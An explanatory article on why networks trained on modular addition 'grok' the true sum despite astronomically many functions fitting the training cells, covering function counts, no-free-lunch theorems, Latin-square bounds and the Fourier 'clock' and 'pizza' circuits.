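# How many functions fit a finite training set, and why the count does not predict what gradient descent learns

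## What are the task, the network and the puzzle?

Training adjusts a neural network until it reproduces a set of examples, in the hope that it will also be right about other cases. The examples alone can't guarantee this, because many functions (rules assigning an output to every input) agree on any finite set of examples and differ elsewhere. In some small tasks we can count these functions exactly, and the wrong ones vastly outnumber the right one. Yet in experiments training often finds the right one, even though the count seems to make a wrong one almost certain. The puzzle also matters for AI safety, where writers have used similar reasoning about the number of goals a trained system might have.

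The standard task for studying the question is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* gives the example of a twelve-hour clock, on which 11 + 2 = 1. For a fixed number p, called the modulus, the task is to add two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, and subtract p if the total is p or more. The result is written (a + b) mod p. Researchers usually choose a prime for p, such as 97 or 113.

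There are p² pairs (a, b), so all the answers fit into a square table. For p = 5 it looks like this:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the 25 cells holds one answer, and every number occurs exactly once in each row and column. Any table with that property is a Latin square.

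An experimenter randomly picks some of the cells for training and holds out the rest. The training fraction is the share of cells used for training, and the held-out accuracy is the share of the remaining cells that the network gets right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used p = 113 and a training fraction of 30%, so about 3,830 of the 12,769 cells were used for training and about 8,940 were held out. Random guessing would get about one in 113 held-out cells right, or just under 0.9%.

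In most applications, a network can fail on new inputs because they differ in kind from the training inputs. That cannot explain a failure here because, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the held-out cells are randomly chosen entries of a finite table.

### Numbers as bare symbols

A person filling in the blanks would have a large advantage because they know that 5 comes just before 6. The network's input doesn't include this information. Each number enters as a token, an arbitrary symbol. In the usual "one-hot" encoding, 5 becomes a list of p digits, all 0 except for a 1 in the place that belongs to 5. The lists for any two numbers differ in exactly two places, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90. The possible answers are likewise p separate labels with no order. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), whose experiments made such tables a standard object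 of study, compared the task to solving a Sudoku.

They also noted that a network that receives only tokens cannot distinguish multiplication modulo a prime, on the nonzero numbers, from addition modulo one less than that prime. One can check this by hand for the prime 5. Modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ (2³ is 8, which leaves remainder 3). Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so renaming 1, 2, 4, 3 as 0, 1, 2, 3 turns the multiplication table into the table for addition modulo 4.

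Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, tested directly whether the names of the tokens matter. They took the addition table for p = 97 and shuffled the names of the rows, the columns and the answers, each with its own random permutation. This can make the formula for the table far more complicated. Written as a polynomial, one such formula has 9,118 terms, while a + b has two. Yet in all 30 runs, spread over ten shuffled tables, the networks fitted the training cells and later generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 1.000. In 24 control runs on randomly assembled Latin squares, with no underlying addition, the networks also fitted their training cells but ended with an accuracy below 0.0014 on the held-out ones. That is worse than guessing, which is possible because any answer already present in the same row or column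 of a Latin square must be wrong. The networks therefore learn a pattern in how the symbols of the addition table combine, and this pattern doesn't depend on the familiar order of the numbers.

### The network and its training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes a very small one for p = 67. Each possible input has a column of 24 weights, and so does each possible answer, for a total of 3,216. Given a and b, the network adds their two columns place by place and replaces every negative entry with zero. Each of the 24 places is a "hidden neuron". The network then scores each possible answer by comparing the resulting 24 numbers with that answer's column, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Power and colleagues used a small transformer,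 the type of network behind current language models, with about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the tokens.

The weights start out random, so the first outputs are no better than guesses. The loss measures how bad the outputs are. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, the network's scores are converted to probabilities, and the loss on a cell is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The training loss is the average over the training cells. Spreading the probability evenly over 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. A loss of 0 would require a probability of 1 on the right answer, which finite scores can approach but never reach. A network can therefore get every training cell right and still reduce its loss further.

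Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss L fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Fleuret's *Stochastic gradient descent* gives the step as wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ), where w is the vector of all the weights and the learning rate η scales the step.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a few randomly chosen examples. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and with a constant learning rate the weights keep fluctuating around a minimum without settling in it, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*. Some of the experiments on modular addition avoid this noise; Nanda and colleagues, for instance, computed the gradient over all the training cells at every step. Most of the experiments use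 Adam or AdamW, variants of gradient descent that adapt the step size for each weight separately.

Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero. In its simplest form, training minimises L + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the pull. The pull continues after the network has fitted its examples. By then the gradient of the loss may be tiny, and weight decay can strongly affect how the weights change. "Training loss" will mean L alone.

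### One function, many settings of the weights

Each setting of the network's weights determines a function. For modular addition, this function is a completed table with the network's highest-scoring answer in each of the p² cells. A great many settings produce the same table.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the systematic reasons for this. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with the weights into and out of each, changes the setting but leaves every output the same. The small network's 24 neurons can be ordered in about 6 × 10²³ ways. If a neuron only replaces negative values by zero, doubling all the weights into it and halving all the weights out of it also leaves its contribution unchanged. Any positive factor works as well as 2, so each function has a continuum of settings. Small changes to the weights can also shift the scores without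 changing which answer scores highest.

Weight settings that compute the same function can still differ in size, and weight decay penalises size. If a neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, their squares add up to 2. If the weights are 2 and ½ instead, the function is the same, but the squares add up to 4.25. The training loss is equal in the two cases, but weight decay penalises the second more.

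"How many?" can mean how many functions there are, counting each completed table once, or how much of the space of weight settings each function takes up. These two measures need not agree.

### Consistent functions and inductive bias

In Zhao's miniature example, p = 5 and the training cells are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. The sum fits all three and gives 1 in the held-out cell (2, 4), but a function that gives 0 or 4 there can fit them equally well. A function is *consistent* if it gives the right answer on every training example, whatever it gives elsewhere. The sum is always consistent. With p = 113 and 30% of the table in training, the number of other consistent functions has thousands of digits.

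The data rule out none of the consistent functions, so if a learner reliably favours one sort over another, something other than the data must be the cause. This cause is called inductive bias. The term does not imply a fault, since a learner without inductive bias could only guess at the held-out cells.

This bias may come from the network's design. Power and colleagues found that the network tends to need fewer training examples to learn operations where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, such as x + y, than similar operations where it does, such as x − y. They suspected that this was partly because a transformer can easily ignore the positions of its inputs.

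Subtler details also matter, including some that don't limit which functions the network can compute. Pearce and colleagues report that their 24-neuron network did not generalise on modular addition, even with weight decay, when they trained its two blocks of weights directly. It generalised only when they wrote at least one block as a product of two matrices and trained those instead. Any such product multiplies out to an ordinary block of weights, so the plain network could have computed the same function, but training did not find it. Their explanation is that the generalising solution has large weights once multiplied out, so weight decay on the plain blocks pushes training away from it.

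### The discovery of grokking

Modular arithmetic became a famous task through an accidental discovery at OpenAI. Researchers there were training small networks on such tables, and as expected, the networks fit the training cells but failed on the rest. Then a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a run, according to remarks Alethea Power made at a 2022 conference, reported by Quanta Magazine. When the team next looked, the network was accurate on the held-out cells. They named the effect grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for understanding something so thoroughly that the observer merges with it, and published it in January 2022.

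The best-known curve in the paper by Power and colleagues is for division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the table and fitted those cells almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out cells hardly rose before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The memorising plateau is the long stretch when the network has fitted the training cells but held-out accuracy is still near chance. For much of it, the loss on the held-out cells was rising, which is usually a signal to stop training.

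Power and colleagues used no weight decay in that run, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In their other comparisons, weight decay helped more than anything else they tried, cutting the number of examples needed by more than half relative to most alternatives. On a table for combining permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the cells in training, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With plentiful data, the delay mostly vanished and the two accuracy curves rose together. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training data but never generalised, even with 95% of the table in training.

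Later experiments have confirmed the effect and shown that it depends heavily on the conditions. In the p = 113 experiment of Nanda and colleagues, which used weight decay, held-out accuracy climbed to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes over the training cells, and the trained network added numbers as angles on a circle. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint, whereas the 2022 division run did. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer of about 12,000 weights many times on arithmetic with small moduli. As Ootani strengthened the weight decay, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20% to 90%, then fell to zero.

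A grokking run shows the whole puzzle in one network. The network gets its training cells right both early on the plateau and after the jump, but in between it moves from one consistent function to another, from a table that is wrong in nearly every held-out cell to one that is right in nearly all of them. The training loss depends only on the scores in the training cells, so two networks with the same scores there have the same loss, whatever they put in the other cells. Limited capacity can't be what forces the network towards the sum either, because Gu and colleagues got the same kind of network to fit tables with no rule behind them.

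Pearce and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. Just before the network generalised, its training loss rose slightly, because shrinking the weights made the fit a little worse. So the training loss cannot explain why the network learns the right function rather than another that fits the training data. The remaining possible explanations are the architecture, the random starting weights, the route that gradient descent takes through the space of weights, and weight decay.

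## How many functions agree with the training examples?

Counting functions for this task means counting the ways to complete the table. Suppose the training examples cover n of the p² cells. A consistent function has the known answer in each of those n cells and can have any of the p answers in each of the other p² − n. No choice restricts another, so the numbers of options multiply:

number of consistent functions = p^(p² − n)

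The same reasoning works for any classification task. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) points out that with C possible answers and |T| held-out inputs, C^|T| functions fit every training example. The paper studies networks that learn a yes-or-no rule for strings of seven 0s and 1s. There are 128 such strings, so training on 64 of them leaves 2⁶⁴ consistent rules, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

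For p = 3 one can list everything by hand. Suppose the three cells on the diagonal are held out:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | ? |

The sum gives 0, 2 and 1 in the held-out cells, but 3³ = 27 completions agree with the six examples. One of the 27 has all three held-out cells right. Six have exactly two right, because there are three choices for the wrong cell and two wrong answers for it. Twelve have exactly one right, and eight have none.

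With p = 113 and a training fraction of 30%, the examples cover 3,830 cells and leave 8,939 held out. The number of consistent functions is 113^8,939, or about 10^18,352. Each new example divides that number by 113, but a training fraction of 95% still leaves 639 held-out cells and about 10^1,311 consistent functions.

A learner can do well without finding the sum exactly, but nearly right functions are also a tiny share of the consistent ones. About 10^397 of the consistent functions get at least 99% of the held-out cells right, which is fewer than one in 10^17,954.

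The count matters because a wide enough network can compute all of these functions. Gu and colleagues give a construction with one hidden neuron per cell. For example, the neuron for the cell (5, 8) adds 1 if a = 5, adds 1 if b = 8, and subtracts 3/2. The result is positive only in that cell, so the neuron can raise the score of any chosen answer there and outputs 0 everywhere else. In practice, Liu (2023) found in *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* that even a small network can memorise a table filled entirely at random.

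### A learner that picks uniformly

A uniform learner picks one of the consistent functions at random, each with the same probability. In the p = 3 example, it gets on average (8 × 0 + 12 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 1 × 3)/27 = 1 of the three held-out cells right, which is no better than guessing.

The result is the same for every table and every training set. Take p = 113 and a held-out cell such as (40, 90), where the right answer is 17. Group the consistent functions so that those in the same group differ only in this cell. Each group has 113 functions, one for each possible answer, so exactly 1/113 of all the consistent functions are right in this cell. The same holds for every other held-out cell, so a consistent function chosen uniformly at random has an expected held-out accuracy of 1/113.

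The uniform learner's chance of getting a held-out cell right does not depend on the number of training examples. Each extra example eliminates most of the consistent functions, but the remaining functions are still evenly divided among the 113 possible answers for every held-out cell. Even with 12,768 of the 12,769 cells in training, 113 functions remain, and the uniform learner has one chance in 113 of getting the last cell right.

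The uniform learner guesses each held-out cell independently, with all 113 values equally likely. Of 8,939 cells it gets about 79 right, with a standard deviation of about 9. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its held-out accuracy reaches τ is no more than exp(−2(τ − 1/p)²|T|), which is below 10^−64 for an accuracy of 10%. Mingard and colleagues included such a learner in their experiments on seven-digit strings, and it did no better than chance. The networks of Nanda and colleagues reached nearly 100% with p = 113 and the same training fraction, so training cannot be close to a uniform choice among consistent functions.

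### What the no-free-lunch theorems average over

The uniform learner chooses at random while the true table stays fixed, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems concern a fixed learner and a varying true function. Wolpert (1996) proved the best-known version in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each beats the other on equally many target functions.

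The p = 3 table shows why. If the true table is equally likely to be any of the 27 consistent ones, a learner that completes the diagonal with the sum's answers, 0, 2 and 1, gets no cells right in 8 cases, one in 12, two in 6 and all three in 1. A learner that writes 0 in every empty cell gets the same results. So does any other learner, because a third of the possible tables agree with whatever it puts in a cell.

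In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method, including the one that always predicts "tasty", makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

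Wolpert's result applies even to procedures that look absurd. Cross-validation sets aside some of the examples and chooses the learning algorithm that predicts them best, while "anti-cross-validation" chooses the one that predicts them worst. The two methods do equally well when averaged over all targets.

This average gives every target function the same weight and covers only inputs outside the training set. The theorem also requires a suitable measure of error, such as zero-one loss, under which an answer is either right or wrong. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that the equivalence fails for other measures, such as squared error. If the true answer is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, always guessing 1 gives an average squared error of 2/3, while always guessing 0 gives 5/3. Guessing the middle value is therefore better even when there is nothing to learn. Held-out accuracy on a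 modular addition table is a zero-one measure, so the theorem applies to it.

This is consistent with a network learning addition. The average is over all 10^26,215 tables with p = 113, nearly all of which have no pattern. A learner can excel on a few tables if it does slightly worse than chance on others.

### Smaller classes of functions

The count so far includes every function that can be made by filling in the table. If there is reason to consider only some of these functions, the count is much smaller.

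One restriction is symmetry, meaning that (a, b) and (b, a) always have the same answer. Some networks impose it by design, such as the 24-neuron network of Pearce and colleagues, which adds the columns for its two inputs. For p = 113 there are about 10^13,223 symmetric functions, and roughly 10^6,500 of them agree with a random 30% of the table. A learner that picked uniformly among those would get about 30% of the held-out cells right, because about 30% of those cells have their mirror image in the training set.

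We can also restrict the count to Latin squares, which leaves only one of the 27 completions in the p = 3 example. The top row already contains 1 and 2, so its empty cell must be 0, and the same reasoning determines the other two cells.

For larger tables the Latin squares are much harder to count. Mathematicians know the exact number only up to order 11, the order being the number of rows. For larger orders they have bounds, which come from building a square one row at a time. The first row can be any of the q! orderings of the q symbols. After k rows, each column has q − k unused symbols. Choosing one for each column independently would give (q − k)^q possible rows, but most of these repeat a symbol. A theorem about matrices, which van der Waerden conjectured and Egorychev and Falikman proved, guarantees that at least a fraction q!/q^q of them do not. Multiplying over all the rows gives

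number of Latin squares ≥ (q!)^(2q) / q^(q²) ≥ (q/e²)^(q²)

where e ≈ 2.718. *On the vertices of the d-dimensional Birkhoff polytope* (2012) traces this style of argument to van Lint and Wilson, who combined the lower bound with a matching upper bound that rests on a theorem of Brègman. For order 5, the two bounds are about 2,078 and 714,000, and the exact number is 161,280.

For order 113, the simple formula (q/e²)^(q²) gives at least 10^15,124 Latin squares, and the sharper expression with factorials gives at least 10^15,447. The upper bound is about 10^15,805, more than 10^350 times larger. *Asymptotic probabilities in random Latin squares* (Kopfová, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes the understanding of the total as still rather poor. But the bounds are enough to show that Latin squares are extremely rare, making up fewer than one in 10^10,410 of all tables, and that there are still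 far too many for 3,830 examples to single one out. The answers in 3,830 cells can form at most 113^3,830 combinations, or about 10^7,863, so on average at least 10^7,583 Latin squares share each combination.

A much smaller class consists of the functions αa + βb + γ modulo p, where α, β and γ are fixed numbers between 0 and p − 1. The sum is the case α = β = 1, γ = 0. There are p³ such functions, or 1,442,897 for p = 113, and only one of them agrees with all the training examples. The difference between two different functions of this form also has this form, and it is zero wherever they agree. If α or β differs, the difference is zero in exactly p cells, because for each value of one input exactly one value of the other makes it zero. If only γ differs, the difference is never zero. Two different functions in the class can therefore agree in at most 113 cells, so any 114 examples rule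 out all but one.

| Class of functions, p = 113 | Size of the class | Members that fit 3,830 random examples |
|---|---|---|
| All tables | 10^26,215 | 10^18,352 |
| Latin squares | 10^15,447 to 10^15,805 | at least 10^7,583 on average |
| Symmetric tables | 10^13,223 | roughly 10^6,500 |
| αa + βb + γ | 1,442,897 | 1 |

Every row of this table has the same number of training examples. A uniform learner limited to the last class would get every held-out cell right, while one that considers all tables would get 0.9% right. The number of wrong functions that fit the data therefore depends on the choice of candidate functions, which the data do not determine.

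### No learner can handle random Latin squares

One might suspect that the uniform learner fails because it is a foolish way to learn, and that a cleverer method could exploit the Latin property. In October 2026, Gu and colleagues proved that this is impossible for typical Latin squares. Suppose someone draws the true table at random from all Latin squares of order q, each equally likely, and then draws the training cells at random. For every learner,

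P(success) ≤ (2e²)^N × q^(−τ(1−α)N)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- q is the order of the square, which need not be prime.
- N = q² is the number of cells.
- α is now the training fraction.
- τ is the held-out accuracy that counts as success: the learner succeeds if it gets at least this share of the held-out cells right.

A learner here is any rule that turns a set of examples into a completed table. The rule can use unlimited computing time, so the theorem covers both gradient descent from a given starting point and a search through every Latin square.

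The proof compares the number of squares on which the learner can succeed with the total number of squares. For a fixed set of n training cells, there are at most q^n combinations of answers. The learner produces one table for each combination, so it can produce at most q^n different tables. It succeeds only if the true square differs from its table in at most r held-out cells, where r is (1 − τ)(N − n), rounded down. At most 2^N × q^r tables are that close to a given one, because there are at most 2^N ways to choose the cells that differ and at most q^r ways to fill them. The learner can therefore succeed on at most q^n × 2^N × q^r squares.

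There are at least (q/e²)^N Latin squares in total, all equally likely. The probability of success is therefore at most the first number, 2^N · q^(n + r), divided by (q/e²)^N. This ratio equals (2e²)^N · q^(n + r − N), and the exponent n + r − N is at most −τ(1 − α)N.

For fixed α and τ, the bound goes to zero as q grows, because q^(τ(1−α)) eventually exceeds 2e², which is about 14.8. At q = 113 and α = 0.3, the bound excludes nothing when τ is below about 0.81, because the formula gives a number greater than 1. At higher accuracies it is very small. The probability of getting 90% of the held-out cells right is below 10^−1,581, and for 99% it is below 10^−3,232. Part of the weakness at lower accuracies comes from rounding in the proof. Using the sharper count of Latin squares and adding up the nearby tables exactly lowers the threshold to about 0.71. Even so, the theorem does not rule out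 a learner that gets half of the held-out cells right at this size.

Another recent result suggests that such a learner is unlikely, at least when it has few examples. Kopfová and colleagues proved that any small, fixed set of h entries that doesn't break the Latin rule appears in a random Latin square of order n with probability close to 1/n^h, which is the probability in a table whose cells are filled independently at random. Seeing a few cells of a large random Latin square therefore gives almost no information about another cell, beyond ruling out the symbols already in its row and column. Their theorem holds for a fixed number of entries as the square grows, so it does not cover a training set that takes up 30% of the table.

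The addition table is a Latin square that networks learn, but it and its renamed versions are too small a share of all Latin squares to affect the average. Renaming its rows, columns and answers in every possible way yields at most (113!)³ tables, or about 10^553, out of at least 10^15,447 Latin squares. A learner could succeed on all of these tables and still fail on almost all Latin squares. Gu and colleagues proved a companion theorem for addition, which shows that among the networks that fit the examples, those with the smallest weights generalise.

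Gu and colleagues' experiments with renamed addition tables and random Latin squares are consistent with this, but they do not test the theorem exactly. They built the random squares from random matchings between rows and columns, which does not guarantee that every Latin square is equally likely. According to Kopfová and colleagues, no known method of drawing Latin squares uniformly is both efficient and proven to work.

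### From a count to a probability

All of these results combine a count with an assumption about probability. The uniform learner picks every consistent function with equal probability, Wolpert's average weights every target equally, and Gu and colleagues draw every Latin square with equal probability. Without such an assumption, we can't use the count of 10^18,352 consistent functions to predict anything about which one a learner will find.

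*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) writes a learner's expected accuracy as a sum over all functions f, where each term is the probability P(f) that f is the true function times the learner's accuracy when f is true. This separates the effect of the world, which alone determines the probabilities, from that of the learner, which alone determines the accuracies. A learner does well if it is accurate on the probable functions. When all functions are equally probable, every learner has the same expected accuracy, which is the no-free-lunch theorem.

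Researchers disagree about how much weight the uniform case deserves. In 1996, Wolpert argued that users can't defend a particular algorithm just by pointing out that the real world isn't uniform, because a non-uniform distribution could just as well favour a rival algorithm. He placed the burden of proof on the algorithm's users. He also showed that algorithms are again equivalent when averaged over all possible distributions. In the 2020 paper, he stressed that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and that the theorems are not an argument for it.

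Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that whoever assumes the uniform distribution has to justify it. In their view, the assumption isn't neutral because it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since every answer in the next cell remains equally likely however many examples one has seen. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected to a similar assignment in 1950 because under it past experience would never affect expectations about the future. Averaging over distributions doesn't remove the problem, because one then has to justify treating all the distributions equally.

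They do accept a weaker conclusion, which does not require a uniform distribution. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This implies that every such learner has an inductive bias, but not that all biases are equally good. It also does not determine which bias a given learner has.

The objection to the uniform distribution is persuasive, and it also applies to the puzzle about training. In that puzzle, we know that the true function is the sum, but we don't know which function training will produce. To predict this from the count, we would need a reason to think that training is equally likely to produce each function that fits the examples, and the count itself isn't such a reason.

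In the p = 3 table, the probability of the sum depends on how one chooses among the consistent functions. If all 27 are equally likely, the sum has probability 1/27. Suppose instead that one tosses a fair coin to decide whether the table will be a Latin square, then picks uniformly among the consistent functions of the chosen kind. The sum is the only Latin square among the 27, so its probability is now 1/2. If one draws α, β and γ at random until αa + βb + γ fits all six examples, the result is always the sum. Bertrand's paradox, a classic problem in probability theory, arises from the same ambiguity about what to treat as equally likely. Drawing a network's weights at random is another way of choosing a function, and it makes some functions far more likely than others.

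## Which of these functions do trained networks compute?

The simplest way to find out is to train many networks on the same cells, each from different random starting weights, and compare the tables they compute. Opus and Lu (2026) did this for p = 113 in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*. They trained 16 small transformers at each of three training fractions, for up to 40,000 passes over the training cells. All 48 networks fitted their training cells.

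With a training fraction of 40%, 7,661 cells were held out. On the memorising plateau, two networks gave the same answer in 2.3% of these cells on average, compared with 0.9% for two learners that choose uniformly among the functions that fit the training set. The 16 networks had therefore learned very different functions, all consistent with the training set. After grokking, all 16 networks gave the same answer in every held-out cell.

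All 16 networks had a held-out accuracy of 100%, so they must agree in every cell. The probability that a uniform learner would reach this accuracy is below 10^−15,728.

With only 30% of the cells used for training, 11 of the 16 networks generalised. They did so late, between passes 28,861 and 37,838, so some of the other five might have generalised with more training. At 25%, none of the 16 did. Opus and Lu used a single random choice of training cells for each fraction, so these results can't separate the effect of the fraction from the effect of which cells were chosen.

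The study's main aim was to compare the networks' weights, but that analysis was invalid. The order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, so comparing two networks' weights requires matching their neurons first. The program reordered the weights but not the biases (constants added to each neuron's input), so the reordered network computed a different function. This error does not affect the agreement figures, which compare the answers of the original networks.

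### The Fourier circuit

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one of their trained transformers and found that it adds numbers as angles on a circle. This works because a full turn returns to the starting point, just as adding p changes nothing modulo p.

The method has three steps. It uses a whole number k, the frequency, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle:

1. Convert a to the angle x = 2πka/p and b to the angle y = 2πkb/p, storing the cosine and sine of each.
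2. Compute the cosine and sine of x + y with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score equals cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z, where z = 2πkc/p, so the last step needs only a weighted sum of cos(x + y) and sin(x + y). For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or p, so the angle x + y − z is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. When p is prime, every other answer has a lower score.

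Take the cell (2, 4) in the table for p = 5, where the right answer is 1. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are 72° apart, so 2 is at 144° and 4 is at 288°. The cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and the sines are 0.588 and −0.951. The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (0.588)(−0.951) = 0.309, and the second gives 0.951. These are the cosine and sine of 72°, which is the position of 1. The scores of the five possible answers, for k = 1 and k = 2, are:

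| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency ranks the right answer first, but the margin is tiny when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its immediate neighbours score 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the margin because each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, while the right answer scores 1 on all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, its immediate neighbours score about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away, score 2.59.

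Waves in the weights could be a by-product of some other method. Nanda and colleagues therefore altered parts of the network and measured the effect on its loss, which was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ before any change:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.
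- For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Replacing these outputs by the formula raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.
- The hidden layer's output has ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Removing those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

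Together, these tests show that the network depends on the five frequencies and needs almost nothing else.

### Different circuits, same table

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can also use the circle in another way. They worked with p = 59 and gave the name "clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. They then trained a transformer with fixed attention. (Attention is the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes, and here both inputs always contributed equally.) This network took the midpoint of the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the method "pizza". Its scores are

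|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. Within a cell, the first factor is the same for every answer, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest. But it shrinks the margin when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, and the method fails when they are exactly opposite. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the method can't distinguish the two pairs even though their sums are 8 and 10.

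Using several frequencies solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the clock network.

Researchers disagree about whether these are two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that in both networks, the inputs to the hidden neurons of a given frequency formed a nearly flat disc, as expected from midpoints, and concluded that the pure clock does not arise in practice. They found a different shape, a torus, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side.

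McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe what the variants have in common. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a set of numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the only number in both sets.

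A prime modulus has no smaller factors except 1, so the networks use approximate cosets. With modulus p = 7 and frequency k = 2, the numbers lie around the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A neuron of this frequency might be active for 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours on the circle. Neurons of other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one that fits all the groups best.

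McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, six randomly chosen frequencies have a 90% chance of giving a margin of at least a tenth of the top score, according to their formula. Multiplying the modulus by ten adds about two frequencies.

Training constrains the function much more tightly than the weights. There are 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113, and so 3.8 million ways to choose five of them. A clock built from any of these choices computes the same function. No frequency suits the task better than another, because multiplying all the numbers by a fixed nonzero number modulo p turns one frequency into another and still leaves an addition table.

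### Can the networks represent the wrong tables?

The count may include functions that the networks could never compute. If the sum were the only function they could compute that fits the training set, we would not need to explain why they learn it.

But on the plateau, the networks that Opus and Lu trained did compute other consistent functions.

Networks can also fit answers that follow no rule. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this widely known in 2017 by showing in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard image classifiers can fit randomly assigned labels. As a similar control, Opus and Lu filled the table for p = 113 with random answers and trained 16 networks on 30% of it. All 16 fitted the training cells, but their average held-out accuracy was 0.90%, against 0.88% for guessing.

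The networks of Gu and colleagues also fitted random Latin squares, and Liu's networks memorised entire random tables. Limited capacity is therefore not a plausible explanation of why trained networks learn the sum.

### Is the sum favoured because its formula is short?

The experiment by Gu and colleagues with renamed addition tables counts against the idea that training prefers simple functions such as a + b, at least if "simple" means having a short formula. Written as polynomials, the ten tables with shuffled names for the rows, columns and answers needed between 9,108 and 9,134 of a possible 9,409 terms. The random Latin squares used as controls needed between 9,107 and 9,127, and every polynomial in both groups had degree 190.

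The number of terms and the degree therefore can't explain why all 30 runs on renamed addition generalised and none of the 24 control runs did.

Renaming the symbols does no harm because the Fourier circuit requires the network to learn a position on the circle for each symbol anyway. It makes no difference whether the symbol at 72° is called 1 or 58.

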